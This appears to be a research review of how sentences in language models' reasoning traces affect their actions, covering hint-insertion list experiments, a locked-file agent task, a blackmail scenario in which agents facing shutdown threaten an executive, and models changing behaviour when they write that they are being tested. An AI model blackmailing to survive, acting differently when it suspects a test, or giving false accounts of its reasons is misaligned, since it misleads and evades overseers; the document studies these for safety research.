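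They wrote 50 requests of the form "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", on subjects from philosophers to fizzy drinks. No request had a single correct answer, but each had one item that models nearly always include, such as Einstein or Coca-Cola. They then placed a first-person hint in the model's reasoning trace to leave this item out, with a justification. The extreme justification was hatred of humans: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN." The plausible one was milder and specific to the item. For Einstein, it was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. The model continued reasoning from the hint and then wrote its list. Three models each answered every question 100 times without a hint, 100 times with the extreme hint and 100 times with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 runs.

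| Share of lists that include the expected item | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The drops range from 56 to 93 points. Qwen3-235B is much larger than any model Garcia tested, so size alone doesn't prevent a sentence in the trace from influencing a model. The results may differ because an arithmetic solution contains working that a capable model can use to reject a wrong last line, while a request for five great scientists contains nothing that refutes a decision to leave one of them out.

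Qwen3-235B removed the item about equally often whether the hint justified the instruction with a rant or a reasonable concern. That is consistent with the instruction, rather than the "because" clause, causing the removal. However, the rates were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference to appear. DeepSeek-R1 complied more often with the extreme hint, by 17 points, which seems odd if the model weighs reasons. But the extreme hint is also more forceful, since it uses "must" where the plausible one uses "should" and repeats the instruction at the end ("NO Einstein"). DeepSeek-R1 may have responded to that emphasis.

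Every hint combined an instruction with a rationale. The experiment therefore shows that a stated decision has a large effect when it comes with a reason, even an absurd one, but it can't show how much of that effect would remain without the reason. Adding a hint that said only "I should avoid Einstein" would have been an easy way to find out.

The effect held for lists of other lengths. In tests with ten questions for each length, the extreme hint lowered how often the item appeared by 78 points in lists of three, 86 in lists of five and 70 in lists of eight. The plausible hint lowered it by 56, 63 and 48 points. Items excluded from lists of five were mostly left out of lists of eight too, despite the three extra places.

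It is also unclear whether an instruction has more effect in the trace than elsewhere. In a case study, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same extreme hint against Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or in the trace. The model dropped Lincoln from the list each time, but described the decision differently. With the hint in the user's message, it wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. With the hint in the trace, it continued in the first person and called the exclusion "my own decision", a phrase it took from the hint. The case study tested only one question, so it can't show that placement never matters.

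Afterwards the researchers asked about the omission, for example "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" A second language model judged whether each reply gave the hint's rationale as the tested model's own reason. With extreme hints, this happened in 1.0% of replies from Qwen3-8B, 5.1% from DeepSeek-R1 and 17.9% from Qwen3-235B. With plausible hints, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The other replies often gave a different reason, such as that the list favoured scientists whose main work fell within the century, or that it aimed for a range of fields.

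These rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every run with a hint, which would include runs where the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain. Including those runs would matter most for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible hints, where the item stayed on the list in 44% of runs. It can't explain why Qwen3-8B almost never gave the reason after an extreme hint, because that model nearly always dropped the item.

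Hao and colleagues go further and suggest that the false explanations are deceptive. They looked for directions in Qwen3-8B's hidden states associated with sycophancy, evil and dishonesty, and found that the states during these explanations aligned with all three. The strongest alignment on any question was 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty. This is weak evidence of deception, especially since dishonesty scored lowest of the three. For anyone overseeing such a model, it matters more that the trace plainly included the cause of the omission, while the model's later account usually did not.

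### Copying as a possible mechanism

One possible explanation for why naming an action makes a language model more likely to take it is that models tend to repeat what is already in their context. This explanation doesn't require the model to reason about the action.

Researchers have attributed some of this to particular parts of the network. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, small components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Some, called induction heads, complete patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This works even for random strings. In the maze, a trace that contains "the correct move here is LEFT" and a request for an answer in similar words would form such a pattern.

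A looser kind of repetition doesn't need the A. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave several older models a question preceded by an irrelevant sentence or a single random word. Words from the earlier text became more probable as answers, typically by a factor of 10 to 100, an effect they call contextual entrainment. It largely disappeared when they switched off the 3–10% of attention heads most responsible. Meaning still had some influence, because a false sentence such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of its last word more than a true one did.

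Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 models and found that reading a whole sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it. For example, after reading "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to produce that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect was weaker in larger models, and 2–4% of the attention heads controlled it.

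The words in the experiments by Niu and colleagues started with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so a hundredfold increase raises even the most likely of them to only about one in ten. A runner-up move in the maze starts with a much higher probability, so a similarly strong effect could easily make it the most likely move. We can only guess whether the effect is similar there, because these experiments measured which words a model repeats after a question, without any reasoning trace, and Liu and Chu turned off the thinking mode of the models that had one.

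The clearest evidence that agents copy actions comes from a gambling task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of ten buttons with different average rewards and a record of earlier presses. They filled the record with random choices, then repeated one of them up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, a pattern the researchers call frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. It tended to pick the most rewarding button it had already tried.

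Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias is left over from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text, and they tried to remove it with reinforcement learning. After this training, the small model's choice of the most common button fell from 70% to 35% when the log contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed high when there were many. These actions all appeared in a log of past events, which prompts a model less strongly than a sentence in its own voice about what to do next. A large model that ignores the log might still follow such a sentence.

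The same task also shows that a trace can single out an action without the model taking it. Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model work through a standard formula that scores each button and raises the score of those the model has seldom tried. The trace identified the best-scoring button 87% of the time. Yet the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried nearly three times as often as the one with the highest score. Having the right figures in the trace evidently influenced the model's choice less than stating the answer outright does in Garcia's problems, although the models and tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

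Simple copying can't be the whole mechanism. A wrong answer in Garcia's header was as available for copying as one in the last line, but Qwen2.5-7B almost always ignored the one in the header. The hints used by Hao and colleagues contain the word "Einstein", yet they make Einstein disappear from the model's answers. A model that only repeated salient words would have named him more often. Copying may still explain why a verdict right before the answer has such a strong effect. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by switching off the induction or entrainment heads in a reasoning model, inserting an action statement in its trace and checking whether the action still follows.

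### Mentions that reject the action

A trace that rejects an action, as in "Deleting the backups would be too risky", could still make the model more likely to take it, because the model may copy what the trace names. The list experiments come closest to testing this for text inside a trace, with a sentence that begins "I should avoid Einstein". The rejection worked in most runs. But Einstein was on more than 99% of lists to begin with, so the test could not have shown whether naming him also made him slightly more likely to appear. That effect would be easiest to see for an action the model rarely takes, where a rejection brings up something the model might otherwise never have considered. Okcu and colleagues inserted no rejected moves in the maze.

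Research on prohibitions in prompts gives some reason to expect them to backfire. Psychologists have long known that people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine language models for a similar effect. They gave each model an instruction of the form "do not mention X", followed by filler of varying length, and measured the probability of X as the next word. In most of the models, X was more probable soon after the instruction than after long filler. One exception was gpt-oss-20b, the model from the maze, which showed little rise or even a fall.

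The "not" may have had nothing to do with the rise. Any word is more likely to recur soon after it appears, and the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A fair test would compare "do not mention X" with a plain mention of X at the same distance. Mann and colleagues also cite earlier research that found an attention head in the small model GPT-2 that suppresses copying, which would make repetition less likely.

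A forbidden concept stays present inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, a forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned. At the last token of the text, however, the signal for the forbidden concept was strongest in the early layers and then faded, while the signal for a concept the prompt merely mentioned stayed strong in the later layers. They suggest that the later layers weaken the forbidden concept as the model moves towards a compliant answer. If so, the model represents the concept and then partly suppresses it, which is roughly what someone writing a rejection would want.

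These experiments all tested words in a prompt. No one has published an estimate of how an agent's writing "I could delete the backups, but that would be too risky" in its trace changes the chance that it deletes them. Reports on traces should therefore not cite these experiments as grounds for treating a rejected option as either a warning sign or a reassurance.

### Why handwritten sentences did so little to blackmail

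These large effects seem to conflict with results from the blackmail scenarios, where handwritten insertions barely changed the agent's final action. Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences about the agent's wish to survive, and these had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, whether the model or someone else had written them. The experiments differ in at least four ways, and no one has varied them one at a time.

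The wording probably matters most. In the maze, the inserted remark gives the answer, and in the list task it gives an order, "NO Einstein", that can be followed in only one way. The sentences meant to deter blackmail were much vaguer, and the sentences about survival supplied only a motive. An agent can take a doubt seriously and still arrive at the same plan or an equally bad one.

Timing also matters. Garcia's wrong answers had their effect when they came last, and the maze remark came immediately before the forced answer. The blackmail agents kept reasoning after the insertion, which gave them time to drop the idea or argue against it, much as gpt-oss-20b corrected most altered digits when it could continue its sums. Forced answers can't explain every result, since the models in the list task also kept reasoning and mostly followed the instruction. But their continued reasoning may have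 reinforced it. In the Lincoln case, DeepSeek-R1 restated the exclusion and then planned the list around it.

The model may drop Einstein more readily than blackmail because the blackmail prompt is full of material that favours the threat, including the affair, the coming shutdown and the man responsible for it. An inserted sentence of doubt leaves all of that in place, and the model can read it again. A request for five scientists contains nothing comparable to keep Einstein on the list. The difference in stakes seems a weaker explanation. The inserted doubts pushed the agent towards the behaviour its developers would want, so high stakes should have made them more effective.

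A cleaner comparison would insert "I will not send this email" into the blackmail traces at the same points as the doubts, then run each trace twice, once forcing an answer and once letting the agent continue. If the refusal stopped the blackmail where the doubts had not, the wording would explain the difference, but if it worked only when the agent was forced to answer, the timing would explain it.

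A statement that someone inserts into a trace may affect a model differently from one the model writes itself. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing a model's trace changed its answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the trace with a wrong one changed answers more often, and on one task it did so more than half the time in every model. An inserted trace can therefore change a model's answer even when the model didn't need a trace to reach that answer.

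Statements that a model writes itself often have little effect on its final response. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined traces in which a model wavers between refusing a request and complying with it. The researchers cut the trace just before and just after each change of stance and generated 100 final responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the changes made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused. Samples of 100 are too small to detect a small shift, but large enough to detect one the size of those in the maze. Experimenters usually choose inserted verdicts that conflict with where the trace was heading. A verdict that the model writes itself may only confirm that direction, as in the résumé task.

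## What happens when only the stated reasons change

In the maze, the arithmetic problems and the list requests, when experimenters changed the verdict in a trace, the action usually changed too. They can also keep the verdict and change only the facts or motives given for it. Suppose an agent's trace contains "beta.log is locked" and, a few lines later, "so I will leave it where it is". Changing "locked" to "unlocked" should make the agent move the file if its decision depends on the lock, but should make little difference if it simply follows the stated plan.

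### An agent that must not move locked files

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task around facts of this kind. A small file system holds three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent issues one command per turn for at most eight turns. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message shows whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether that file is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out which files are locked by tracking the flips.

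The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can act with or without a reasoning trace. Without one, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, and Qwen3.5-9B in 15.2%. With a trace, the rates were at most 2.3% and 4.8%. Keeping the traces from earlier turns in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by another 0.5 points, so nearly all the reduction came from reasoning written just before the command.

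To find out what in that reasoning helped, Mouseli and Moayedi placed different text before the command in 400 saved decisions per model. The table shows how many of the resulting attempts targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own trace | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
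| A trace from another episode | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own trace | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

The dots show that extra tokens alone don't help, and the trace from another episode shows that fluent reasoning about the wrong files doesn't either. The most surprising result came from the correct table, which gave the models every fact they needed. They could report a file's lock status almost perfectly when asked, yet about a third of Qwen3-8B's attempts still targeted locked files. Qwen3-8B also broke the rule more often in total than with no text, because it largely stopped checking files (18 checks instead of 155) and issued nearly twice as many move commands.

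So correct facts were not enough to produce correct actions. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the facts, because the table came after an empty reasoning block and wasn't phrased as the model's own thinking. A model may give less weight to a bare table than to a sentence written as its own reasoning.

### Swapping the whole trace, then editing only the facts

Mouseli and Moayedi next built pairs of histories that differed in a single fact. The first message listed a log file as locked in one version and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in either history mentioned that lock. The model wrote a trace for each version. Acting on its own traces, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and in none when it was locked.

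The next test combined the prompt that listed the file as locked with the trace the model had written for the unlocked version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the trace stayed the same, changing the lock status in the prompt affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

A swapped trace contains both facts and a plan, as did the borrowed traces in the maze. To separate the two, Mouseli and Moayedi edited the model's own traces, reversing only the explicit statements about the file's lock, so that "beta.log is locked" became "beta.log is unlocked". They left questions, conditional sentences and plans unchanged. As a control, they put the same lock words in capital letters, which preserved the meaning. Of the 114 traces that Qwen3-8B had written for the locked version, 107 contained at least one statement they could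 edit.

None of those 107 edited traces led Qwen3-8B to move the file. In the unlocked version, it moved the file in 41 pairs instead of 42. Qwen3.5-9B's choices about moving the file didn't change. Across both models, reversing the stated facts changed that choice in one pair, whereas swapping whole traces had changed it in dozens.

The edit did affect the model in other ways. When asked whether the file was locked, Qwen3-8B typically favoured "locked" by odds of about 4,000 to 1 with the capitalised control, but only about 12 to 1 after the edit. The edit also made the forbidden move command roughly 67 times as probable, but the command's typical probability had started below one in a trillion, so it remained far less likely than the alternatives. On a logarithmic scale, the edit had 28% of the effect of a full swap.

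In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B may have followed the instruction rather than the stated fact. After the edit, the trace listed alpha.log as unlocked, which favoured moving the file, but it still contained the conclusion "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)". The agent left the file alone.

Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that the action appears to follow the conclusions and plan of the trace. This is probably right, but their edit missed statements that used pronouns ("it's unlocked") or covered several files at once, and the prompt still contained the original fact. They also didn't run the opposite edit, which would keep every lock statement and reverse only the plan. If that made Qwen3-8B move the locked file in about 40 pairs, the plan would account for nearly the whole effect of the swap. Without that test, some of the effect could come from the missed statements, or from everything in a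 swapped trace supporting the same action.

The edit also came after the model had finished reasoning, so it shows how the model uses a completed trace but not how it arrived at its plan. Facts matter at that earlier stage, since changing a single lock value in the prompt changed both the trace and the action. A stated reason could therefore have a large effect on the plan but almost none on the action once the plan is written. To measure the effect on the plan, an experimenter would have to reverse the lock statement, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

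### Old notes and flipped locks

Notes from earlier turns give similar evidence about facts and plans. Mouseli and Moayedi kept only some sentences from the agent's earlier replies and made it act without new reasoning. With no notes, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule 9.75 times per 100 decisions. Keeping only sentences that stated a lock lowered this to 6, barely better than the 6.5 from repeating the word "Noted." to the same length. Keeping only sentences with action words such as "move", "check" or "should" lowered it to 3.25, and keeping all the notes lowered it to 1.

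The differences in Qwen3-8B were smaller and could be due to chance. The models also broke the rule less often partly because they did less of the task. With only the action sentences, Qwen3.5-9B attempted 45 moves or deletions, compared with 95 with no notes.

Notes can also mislead the model when they are out of date. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly stated that a file was unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could read its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With both new reasoning and the notes, it still moved the file in 21. This result shows that old notes influence the action, but they often contain plans as well as facts, and it doesn't show which of these is responsible.

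When a lock had flipped since the first message, swapping traces still affected Qwen3-8B but changed very little for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B moved the currently locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped trace and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped trace and in 7 with its own.

This exception probably doesn't mean that Qwen3.5-9B ignores its trace. With its own traces, it moved the file in only 7 pairs when the file was currently locked and 12 when it was unlocked. If neither trace usually recommends a move, swapping them usually can't cause one. On comparison pairs without a flip, the model moved the locked file in 155 of 303 pairs with a swapped trace and in none with its own. It seems to have failed to work out the new lock in its reasoning, and then acted on that reasoning.

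### The wish to survive as a motive for blackmail

Lock statements are facts about the task. A trace may also include motives, which readers tend to find more alarming. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, the agent learns from company emails that it will be shut down and that an executive is having an affair. Its trace often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take these as the reason for the threat that follows.

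Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Sentences about survival had almost no effect on the outcome. They scored between 0.001 and 0.003 on the stricter importance measure, which uses only continuations where the idea never returns. If the outcomes were evenly split between two options, a score that size would mean a shift of about two to four percentage points. These sentences also took fewer rounds of resampling to eliminate than any other kind, between one and four.

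Scores were higher for sentences in which the agent formed a plan or identified leverage, such as the observation that the executive's affair gives it power over him. This suggests that a fact that makes a particular action possible matters more than a statement of what the agent wants. The observation about the affair is also a stated reason, so the result doesn't show that stated reasons in general have no effect.

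The low score for survival is better supported than the high score for plans. All categories scored about the same on the simpler importance measure, so the difference between survival and plans depends on the stricter one. That measure can inflate the score of any sentence that usually accompanies blackmail, but it is much less likely to hide a real effect. The labelling rules also put plans that emphasised survival into the survival category, which should have raised that category's score if it had any effect.

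Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves. Their methods examine only text, and a model's internal states may not match what it writes.

The prompt is another reason for caution. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" from the trace leaves two things in the prompt: the shutdown notice in the emails, and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the agent's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The threat of shutdown could therefore influence the model even when the trace doesn't mention survival, so deleting the sentence could have a small effect even if the survival motive has a large one. To test the motive itself, researchers would have to change the emails.

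### Reasons for inviting a job candidate

Stated reasons seem to have more effect in the résumé task. Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés on which Qwen3-8B was undecided. On average, it invited the candidate 46% of the time. They generated 500 traces for each résumé under each of four names, and generated one continuation from each sentence of every trace. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much the invitation rate changed, on average, when the model wrote a sentence from each group.

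In their summary, remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the most common sentences pushing the model towards rejection. Details unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, also hurt. The results for individual résumés are less tidy:

| Sentence | Change in the invitation rate |
|---|---|
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 points on one résumé |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 points on one résumé |
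| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3 points on four résumés |
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." (and close variants) | +1.2 to +7.5 points on all eight résumés |
| "Okay, let's see." | −1.6 to +2.0 points on three résumés |

"Okay, let's see", in the last row, gives no reason, yet its measured effect ranges from −1.6 to +2.0 points. A one-point effect of "overqualified" in either direction therefore means little. Seniority does seem to count against candidates, since several other remarks about it lowered the invitation rate, but the word "overqualified" is a poor example of a reason that determines the decision.

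These effects are about the same size as the one estimated for survival sentences in the blackmail scenario. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the résumé measure understates the effect of a reason the model would have written anyway. Still, a single stated reason changes the outcome by a few points in both tasks. That is a weaker contrast than the two summaries suggest, since one describes a motive that does nothing and the other describes reasons that drive decisions. Small effects can add up, though, because a trace about a candidate contains many such remarks.

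Only the sentence about whether to interview has a clear effect on every résumé. Macar and colleagues think it frames the decision as one about an interview rather than a job offer, so the standard should be lower. That would make it a stated reason. But the sentence also names the action without recommending it, so the mention alone might cause the effect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the model didn't write a matching sentence about rejection often enough for it to appear in the results.

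The candidate's name influenced which reasons the model wrote. Macar and colleagues compared traces for stereotypically Black female names and White male names, which had shown the largest difference in invitations. Sentences more common for one group tended to have effects that matched the difference in decisions, with a modest correlation of 0.25. In a statistical model, the presence or absence of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap. The reasons may contribute less than that, because the 77.5% figure comes from correlations, not resampling, and any sentence that merely announced the decision would also appear to account for it.

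### Does it matter if the model writes that it is being tested?

Models sometimes write in a reasoning trace that the situation looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. This is an unusual stated reason because it expresses a belief about the situation and names no action. If stating that belief makes a model behave better, a safety test overstates how well the model will behave in ordinary use.

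Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff tested eight open-weight models in 2026 and found that a remark in the trace about being evaluated had little effect. They used 500 items from each of four areas: harmful requests, scenarios that reward misbehaviour, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated into a trace and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to evaluation. In another experiment, they cut traces just before the first remark about being evaluated and resampled the rest until it contained no such remark.

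Cohen's ω measures the difference between two distributions of answers. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting the sentence about a third of the way through the trace gave an ω of at most 0.06 in any of the four areas, and removing naturally occurring remarks gave at most 0.12. Inserting the sentence at the start had larger effects. On political questions, it made non-committal answers 11.3 points more common (ω = 0.27), while the same kind of sentence placed later had almost no effect on the answers (ω = 0.01).

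In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, published by the AI research company Goodfire in May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom argue that a model's remark about being tested does change its behaviour. Knecht and colleagues point out that this causal result comes from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark, FORTRESS, a set of requests for dangerous help. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when their traces treated the situation as a test. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025), Fan, Zhang and colleagues found that spontaneous remarks about a test were associated with more refusals and higher safety scores, but this does not show that the remarks caused either.

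| Researchers | Models and task | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knecht and colleagues | Eight open-weight models; safety, alignment, moral and political questions | Inserted a remark a third of the way in | ω of 0.06 or less |
| Knecht and colleagues | The same | Resampled until the remark was gone | ω of 0.12 or less |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Kimi K2.5; requests for dangerous help | Manipulated the trace | Awareness raised measured safety |
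| Schoen and colleagues | OpenAI models; covert actions | Changed reasoning about being tested | Fewer covert actions when aware |

Where the remark appears may explain part of the disagreement. Knecht and colleagues found larger effects at the start of the trace, possibly because a model that begins with the idea that it is being tested can build the rest of its reasoning on it. When the remark comes a third of the way through, the model's earlier reasoning also influences what follows. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

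The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict with Aranguri and Bloom, because Knecht and colleagues also included Kimi K2.5 among their eight models. The task probably matters more. Most models already behaved well on Knecht and colleagues' safety and alignment questions, which left little room for the remark to improve their behaviour. Requests that a model sometimes grants and sometimes refuses leave more room. In the blackmail scenario, the UK AI Security Institute observed that Kimi K2.5 was about as likely to blackmail someone whether or not its trace mentioned a test.

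Averages across models can also hide large effects. Knecht and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning political answers, while other models became more non-committal, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the average. On safety, nearly all the effect came from one model, Qwen3-32B.

The type of test mentioned in a trace may matter more than the mention of a test itself. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks in Qwen3-32B's traces on FORTRESS that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 points more often after the first kind. An inserted sentence that mentions only an evaluation doesn't specify the type, so its average effect could be close to zero even if the two interpretations had strong, opposite effects. The gap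 doesn't prove that the remarks affected compliance, because a plainly dangerous request is more likely both to look like a test of boundaries and to be refused.

A model that writes "the user is testing my boundaries" also comes close to saying that it should refuse. This hint of refusal may matter more than the belief that a test is under way, much as plans outweighed lock statements in the file task.

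### When the cause lies outside the remark

A model may behave differently in tests because of something in the prompt or in its hidden state, and mention the test only as a side effect. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compares 32,170 runs across six models and finds refusal rates 7.5 to 13 percentage points higher on prompts labelled as evaluations. Cues in the prompt predicted refusals more reliably than remarks in the trace did. This is only a correlation, and prompts written for safety tests may contain more requests that a model should refuse.

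*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a note to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation made almost all the models mention evaluation more often in their reasoning traces, and it greatly reduced the bias. But the models could read the note directly, so the reduction may not have depended on what they wrote in the trace.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the effect of the text from that of its internal causes. They looked for neurons, single units of the network, whose activity differed between sentences about a test and the rest of the trace. They held those neurons' activity at its level during the other sentences. The model QwQ-32B almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests.

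Refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%, so removing such remarks cannot explain the drop there. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons left the rate at 54.5%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing text explains at most 4–10% of the overall drop, with uncertainty intervals that include zero. About half of the drop occurred because the originally targeted neurons also promote refusal directly. The rest may reflect unstated awareness of being tested, or other internal changes.

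The 4–10% is a share of the overall drop and doesn't measure the remark's effect where it occurs. In Feng and colleagues' study, between 12.6% and 51.8% of traces mentioned a test, depending on the model and test set. A remark that is missing from many traces can't explain much of an average change, even if it strongly affects the traces that contain it. Their result still shows that researchers who alter a model's internal sense of being tested can't attribute the change in behaviour to the words alone.

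Behaviour can also persist after the stated reason is removed from the trace. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write Python code with more type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the traces until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

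*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for the same separation in six ordinary models. An internal signal that distinguishes tests from normal use barely predicted which outputs would mention a test (rank correlation stayed below 0.19). This may be partly because mentions were rare. In every model, at least 93.9% of outputs showed no awareness of a test, which left little variation to predict.

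The evidence on both sides is consistent with the remark having a modest effect. It can change behaviour when it comes at the very start of the trace, as it did on political questions, and perhaps when it suggests what to do. When a model mentions a test midway through its reasoning, removing the mention usually changes little, because the prompt and the hidden state that produced it remain. A safety tester who deletes such remarks has therefore not shown how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

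### Knowing the best choice and making another

In all these experiments, researchers changed the reasons and looked for a change in the action. Schmied and colleagues found a complementary failure in their button task, which they call the knowing-doing gap: a model can reason correctly and still take the wrong action. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model worked out the correct button in 87% of its traces. In those traces, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the one that had given the best rewards so far.

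This only appears to contradict the file task, in which the models followed their traces even when the prompt contradicted them. Schmied and colleagues counted a trace as correct if its scores identified the right button, and a set of scores is closer to the table of locks than to a plan. With both the scores and the table, the model often chose badly despite having all the information it needed.

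The record of past rewards in the prompt may also have made the model more likely to choose the familiar button. The formula favours seldom-tried buttons, so the button with the highest score can have a poor record or none at all. To choose it, a model inclined to repeat previously rewarded choices would have to follow the calculation rather than the record.

It would help to know how many of the correct traces also named the button the model would press. If most stopped at the scores, the gap would fit the result of the file task, where facts without a plan had a limited effect. If most ended with "so I will press the blue button" and the model then pressed another one, the gap would be evidence that a model can also fail to follow a plan it has stated.

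## When the decision comes before the words

A model that works out the right button and then presses another may have chosen before it did the calculation. Early decisions are also the main alternative explanation for an apparent mention effect. If the model has already decided to delete the backups, the sentence "I will delete the backups" only reports a decision it would have carried out anyway.

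An early decision can make a model more likely both to name an action and to take it, much as the type of ticket did in the earlier example. The two can therefore be correlated even across runs on a single prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent with the full disk runs 100 times. In 70 runs, something early in the trace leads it to decide on deletion, and it always deletes the backups. It writes "I will delete the backups" in 65 of those runs. In the other 30 runs it never deletes them, though in two it writes the sentence and later drops the plan. The agent therefore deletes the backups in 97% of the runs that contain the sentence and 15% of the runs that don't. But if the sentence were removed from those 65 traces, the agent would still delete the backups, because the earlier decision causes the deletion.

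The early cause must be either a decision made before the trace begins or a word sampled early in the trace. Two runs on the same prompt have the same hidden state until the model samples a different word. A decision made before the trace begins can therefore explain why a model treats two prompts differently, but not why it deletes the backups in one run and keeps them in another run on the same prompt. That difference has to start with a sampled word, but it is still unclear whether the action statement matters or earlier words had already settled the outcome.

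### Forced answers at successive prefixes

One way to date a decision is to interrupt the model again and again and demand an answer each time. Okcu and colleagues did this at up to 80 points in each maze trace, for 98,310 prefixes in total. If â_k is the move with the highest probability after prefix k, the commitment point is

k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for every j ≥ k }

The commitment point is the earliest prefix after which the preferred move no longer changes. Its median position was 49% of the way through the trace. Where the trace stated the final move as its conclusion, the preference had stabilised before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens. Most of these conclusions therefore came too late to have caused the preference.

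Earlier mentions are harder to rule out as an influence. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter, and it rose just as much among prefixes that came before any mention of a candidate move. So repetition of a named move can't explain the whole rise. But the model typically names a candidate fairly early, so the late prefixes without a mention come only from traces where it named one later than usual, and those traces may be unusual in other ways. Only 37% of decisions reached their commitment point before the first mention. In the rest, the model had already named a candidate when its preference last changed, and the mention may have contributed.

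"Commitment" also suggests something firmer than what was measured, because the commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before that point. Even at prefixes where the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model later switched away from it at least once in 8.9% of cases. Some early commitment may be little more than a habit of choosing RIGHT. Before any reasoning, the model gave the eventual move an average probability of 0.66 when that move was RIGHT, but only 0.14 when it was UP or DOWN. The model also committed earliest when it chose RIGHT.

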